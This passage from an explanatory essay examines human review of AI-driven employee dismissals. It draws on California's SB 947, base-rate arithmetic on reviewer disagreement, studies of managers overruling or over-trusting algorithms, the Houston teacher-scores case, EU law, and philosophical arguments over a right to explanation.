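On the lenient reading, corroboration may catch few errors, because a reviewer who looks for support will find some in most people's files. Suppose 25 of the firm's 500 dismissals are wrong, and she finds support for 95% of the correct dismissals and 60% of the wrongful ones. She then blocks ten wrongful dismissals and about 24 correct ones. The other 15 wrongly dismissed people will receive the written notice the Act requires, which must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.

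### Undefined terms and weak penalties

These duties apply only if the employer "primarily" relied on the system, and the Act doesn't define that word either. A manager who fires someone because of a low score and a lukewarm reference could describe the score as the main reason or as one of two. In its guide *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects this to be the main dispute in early cases and notes that no regulator has yet issued guidance.

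New York City's audit law has a similar gap, but California adds a rule about proof. Once somebody shows that an employer used a system for a decision, the employer has to show that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a reason to keep records of how people reached their decisions. (The clause speaks of a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". Earlier drafts covered deactivation, meaning the removal of a gig worker from an app, and the legislature changed the wording elsewhere to "disciplinary or termination". Law firms read the clause as covering dismissals, but an employer might argue otherwise.)

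The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each of the firm's 500 dismissals broke the law once, the total would be $250,000, although courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. According to another article in the National Law Review, employees cannot sue on their own behalf for lost wages or distress. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and employees can seek penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act. The law that sets the $500 penalty also excludes independent contractors, some defence and aerospace work, and employees whose union contract explicitly waives it and protects them from algorithmic management by other means.

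The law is narrow partly because it needed the signature of the governor, who had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that the earlier bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected contractors. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes the governor's complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools.

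### What a disagreement is worth

A reviewer who disagrees with the system has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the system is right about 99% of the firm's 10,000 employees. The reviewer judges every file without seeing the verdicts and is right about 80%. There are only two possible verdicts, and a mistake by the system doesn't make a mistake by the reviewer more or less likely. Then, on average:

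| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 7,920 | 1,980 |
| System wrong | 80 | 20 |

The system and the reviewer disagree about 2,060 of the 10,000 people, or 20.6%. The system is right about 1,980 of these, or 96%. If the reviewer overruled the system whenever they disagreed, her verdict would stand in every case, and the firm would have 2,000 errors instead of 100.

Yet the disagreements also contain 80 of the system's 100 errors. The system is wrong in about one disagreement in 26, compared with one agreement in 397. So a disagreement strongly justifies a second look at the file, even though it is a poor reason to overrule the system. By closely reviewing the disagreements, which make up a fifth of the files, the firm could catch four fifths of the errors.

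The second look has to be very good, though. Suppose a panel re-examines the disputed cases and is right with probability q, independently of the system and the first reviewer. When it sides with the reviewer, the odds that the system was wrong are

(80 / 1,980) × q / (1 − q)

These odds favour the reviewer only if q is above 96.1%. A panel that is right 90% of the time and makes the final decision would make about 206 errors in the disputed cases. Adding the 20 errors that nobody noticed brings the total to about 226, more than double what the firm would have had without review. A panel that is right 99% of the time would reduce the total to about 41.

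People who are right 80% of the time won't reach 96% by reading the same file again. They need evidence that could settle a question of fact, such as an email in which the warehouse admits to causing the delays. If the dispute is about how much weight to give the three trainees, such evidence may not exist, and a second opinion adds little.

The 96% is also an average over all verdicts, and it can be badly misleading about dismissals. Suppose the system is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad employees, and it fails 500 people out of 10,000. Then about 408 of the 10,000 really fall short. The system correctly fails 404 of them and wrongly fails 96 of the 9,592 people who meet the standard, so almost one dismissal in five is wrong.

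The reviewer would object to about 77 of the 96 wrongful dismissals and 81 of the 404 correct ones, so roughly half of her objections would be justified. If the firm cancelled every dismissal she objected to, it would save 77 good employees' jobs and keep 81 people who fall short. Many employers would accept that, and a dismissed employee certainly would. She would also fail some 1,900 people whom the system passed, but the system is wrong about only three of them, so these disagreements are almost useless for finding its errors.

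If only five of the 500 dismissals were wrong, however, she would object to about 103 and be right in four of those cases. The chance that an objection is right therefore depends on how many dismissals are wrong, which the firm can estimate only by checking a sample blind.

Human review catches fewer of an AI system's errors when the reviewer tends to make the same ones, as often happens when both read the same incomplete file. Suppose a reviewer of yes-or-no decisions is right 80% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time when the system is wrong. She will then object to only 30% of the system's errors and let the other 70% pass.

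The firm can also use this calculation to test its reviewers. Even if all 500 dismissals were right, someone who judged the files independently and was right 80% of the time would object to about 100 of them. If the firm's reviewers object to only two, they either judge far better than most supervisors or are not really judging the files themselves.

### Managers who overrule a test

Managers seem to object to an algorithm's ratings even when their own judgment is no better. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that began using an online test to hire people for a low-skilled service job. A proprietary algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red based on their answers, with green the best. The firms encouraged recruiting managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whom they liked.

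Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired someone with a worse colour rating on the test while an applicant with a better one went unhired. The managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions because they learned something in interviews that the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

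The test was useful. Introducing it lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average rate of exceptions, but by only about 9% where that rate was one standard deviation above average.

Hoffman and colleagues could also follow some of the people managers had passed over, because managers hired them in a later month. Passed-over greens and yellows stayed 12% to 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them from the same pool. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

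The study was not an experiment, and its main weakness is that its data don't include job offers. A manager whose green applicants all took other jobs would look like one who had ignored the test. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this problem is less likely. Length of stay is also a narrow measure of quality, but it mattered to these firms because new workers spent weeks in paid training and half of those who left did so within 99 days. Exceptions also brought no clear gain in hourly output among the quarter of workers for whom it was recorded.

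These workers did a single, simple task, and the test was designed to predict how well they would do it. A manager who has worked with someone for three years knows much more about them than a recruiter does after an interview, so her objection to a dismissal may deserve more weight. The finding is also an average over managers, so some exceptions may have been right, but the firm cannot tell from the average which ones.

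### Reviewers who stop looking

Overruling too often is one failure, and the opposite one is not looking at all. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes the temptation with a simple model. Let a correct decision be worth 1 to the reviewer, and let C be the cost of examining a case properly. After seeing the machine's signal, she thinks there is a probability P that the candidate is good. Examining the case pays only if

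C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C

If C is 0.05, she looks only when she thinks there is at least a 5% chance that following the machine would be a mistake. A more accurate machine pushes P towards 0 or 1, so she looks less often. Dell'Acqua proves that the pair can then make worse decisions with a better machine. The firm's reviewer needs half a day per file, so if the system errs once in 100 verdicts, she would work 50 days for each error and might still miss it.

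He assumes in his model that effort always leads to the right answer. This is reasonable if the reviewer could have done the machine's job, but not if the machine judges better than she does. In that case she has even less reason to make the effort, since it might only lead her to overrule a correct verdict.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, and asked the recruiters to pick candidates on mathematical ability alone, so each choice had a correct answer. He randomly gave each recruiter advice from a perfect predictor, from an AI that was right 85% of the time, from one that was right 75% of the time, or no advice. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. Those with the 85% AI spent less time and effort on the applications than those with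 the 75% AI, and Dell'Acqua reports that they were less accurate. The difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same results. By his reading, recruiters chose correctly 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The last two figures are nearly the same, though the better AI alone would have scored 85%. Recruiters who had the better AI must therefore have overruled it in more than a tenth of cases, and they were wrong more often than right when they did.

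The gap between the two AI groups was clearer on a second measure that included the recruiters' confidence, but Collins points out that it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in several phrases as well as in the stated accuracy, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. Collins doubts that the gap in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, though he is more optimistic about the effects on time and effort.

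Reviewers can also adopt a system's prejudice. Wilson and others (2025) had 528 people choose among job candidates with advice from a simulated AI that favoured some racial groups. In *BiasLab*'s (2026) summary, people chose from each group at equal rates without AI, but with a biased AI they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The main candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little else to go on and weren't ignoring better evidence when they followed the advice. A reviewer who can't see any difference between two employees is in a similar position. She would probably have treated them equally on her own, so her approval of a verdict that treats them differently is no evidence that the verdict is correct.

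Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would help people like those in the last study, who trusted a bad tool too much, but it would do harm in a case like the first study, where managers already trusted a good tool too little. The firm can instead change the review procedure. Reviewers could write down their own verdict before they see the system's, so that their judgment stays independent. The firm could also slip in files with verdicts it knows to be wrong, say five in every hundred, so that careful reviewers regularly find errors, and pay a bonus for each one caught.

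### Teachers who could not check their scores

An employee who appeals can supply facts that neither the system nor the reviewer had, because the records omit them. She can do this only if she learns what the assessment was based on. In 2017, a federal court in Texas considered what happens when employees can't find this out.

Houston's public schools rated teachers partly by value-added scores, which a private company, SAS, calculated with secret software. The district treated low scores as grounds for ending a teacher's contract. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, several teachers and their union argued that this violated the Constitution, which requires "due process of law" before a public body takes away a job that someone has a legal claim to keep.

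The judge didn't decide whether value-added scores measure good teaching. The district won on that issue because the Constitution only requires a public employer's policy to be rational, and a crude measure can be rational. The teachers did better with their claim about procedure. Under earlier decisions, a school that dismisses teachers in their position has to give reasons detailed enough for them to show any error. The Houston teachers couldn't do this because they had no access to the equations or the code, the district did not check the company's calculations, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the limited access he had during the case.

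A teacher who found an error in the data would also have been unable to get their score corrected. The scores depended on one another, and the district had told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score because doing so would require rerunning the whole analysis at great expense and might change everyone else's results.

The judge ruled that the procedural claim could go to trial. He reasoned that the company was entitled to its trade secrets, but that a public employer that cannot give teachers a fair chance to challenge secret scores may have to stop using them for dismissals. The district settled that October, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they could not verify.

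The Houston case differs from the firm's in two ways. The constitutional guarantee binds public employers, while a private American firm can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. Houston's scores were also opaque mostly because of secrecy. As in Washington, an expert with the code and the data could have recalculated them, but a dismissed employee of the firm could not have the judge system's verdict checked that way.

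A dismissed employee could still check what went into her score. Under SB 947, she can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data if the system was the primary basis for her dismissal. An article in the National Law Review suggests that this might include the kinds of data, the period they covered and how they contributed to the score. The June version of the bill would have given her the last 12 months of the data, the system's output and the vendor's name. A description may be too vague to show that the system is missing data from her best month.

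The same article shows how even limited rights can expose an error. A sales representative loses his job after a tool reports that his activity is declining, and his employer notifies him that a manager confirmed this from the customer records. His lawyer requests the data under SB 947 and California's privacy law. If the customer records show no decline, the employer's own answers contradict its reason for dismissing him.

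### What European law requires

Employees in the European Union have rights under several laws, which overlap and start at different times.

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision with serious effects that is based solely on automated processing. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, they can demand that a human intervene, put their own case and contest the result. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

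A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an employer to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a manager sign each dismissal. In that case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it in deciding about a contract. The case concerned lending, but similar reasoning could apply to a vendor's rating that managers nearly always follow.

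In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice decided what counts as "meaningful information" about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that anyone in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Explaining how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

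An explanation of what would have changed the verdict is helpful when nobody can follow the system, since the firm could produce it by running the system on altered copies of the employee's file. Perhaps she would have passed with 34 deadlines met instead of 31, or with two fewer complaints. Such statements can be accurate even if nobody knows why the system uses those thresholds. But many changes may reverse a verdict, and whoever writes the explanation chooses which to mention. An employer could report the deadlines and leave out that she would also have passed without her medical leave.

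The EU's AI Act goes further for employment. It classes as high-risk the systems that employers use to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor and evaluate performance. Developers must achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't require the systems to be free of error. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell workers before using the system. The overseers need to understand what the system can and cannot do, be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to disregard its output. They don't have to follow every step of its reasoning. The Act also creates a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

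None of the high-risk duties apply to employers yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act to postpone those for employment until 2 December 2027.

The Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, gives the most specific protection to people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account or end their contract, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give a precise and properly supported reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. These rights also cover self-employed workers, whom California's law leaves out.

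A platform could satisfy a rule that a human must decide by employing someone to approve 500 closures a day without thinking about them, and the firm could do the same with its dismissals. The duty to answer each worker precisely and in writing is probably the stronger safeguard, because such an answer is hard to write without opening the file.

### Whether a correct verdict is enough

These laws reflect a disagreement about what employers owe the people they judge. One view is that employers owe them a correct verdict, and that explanations and appeals matter only as ways of reaching one. On this view, people would have no grounds for complaint if a system made fewer mistakes without explanations or appeals.

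Kate Vredenburgh disagrees, arguing in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions about them. To do this, an employee needs to know before a decision what the firm rewards, so that she can decide how to work or whether to look for another job. Afterwards, she needs to know how the firm applied its rules to her, so that she can point out a mistake or hold someone responsible. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to be told both how an institution's rules led to its decision and why those rules are justified.

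Accuracy alone would not satisfy this interest. If the system correctly fails a man every year for the same reason, and nobody can tell him what it is, he can neither improve nor argue that the reason shouldn't count.

Elanor Taylor argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) that the kind of explanation that would serve the purposes of a right to explanation is difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. She recommends pursuing those purposes by judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further in *No Right to an Explanation*, and deny that people have such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

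Taylor's objection is strongest against a demand for the system's full reasoning. Vredenburgh's employee can get much of what she needs without it. The firm can publish its standard, show her the facts it used and tell her which changes would have altered the verdict. People can also defend or attack the standard without knowing anything about neural networks. But she still cannot learn how the system weighs things like teamwork, for which it may follow no rule that anyone could state. In those cases, the firm has to either accept a verdict it cannot explain or use a cruder rule that it can explain.

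Judging the system by outcomes is also difficult in practice when the outcomes are dismissals, because the firm learns of many errors only through appeals. Employees who aren't told why they were dismissed have little basis for an appeal. If the firm stopped giving reasons because the system rarely seemed wrong, it would lose some of the evidence for that belief.

It is fair to compare an AI system with human managers, who often give poor or invented reasons for their decisions. An employer that now dismisses people without explanation can't complain that its software doesn't provide one. But a manager can be made to answer questions, and his answers can be checked against what he did in other cases. If the system makes the decision, someone at the firm has to answer those questions, even if she can say only which facts counted and why the firm trusts the system to judge them.

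How much accuracy an employer should give up to get explanations depends on who would be harmed by the mistakes. If a system with a strong tested record identifies a surgeon as dangerous but cannot explain why, a hospital might reasonably take him off the operating list at once, on full pay, while people look for the reason. His patients would otherwise run a risk they had never agreed to. If the system gives a similar verdict on an accounts clerk, waiting costs the firm some money, and it can afford to keep her until somebody can tell her what she did wrong.
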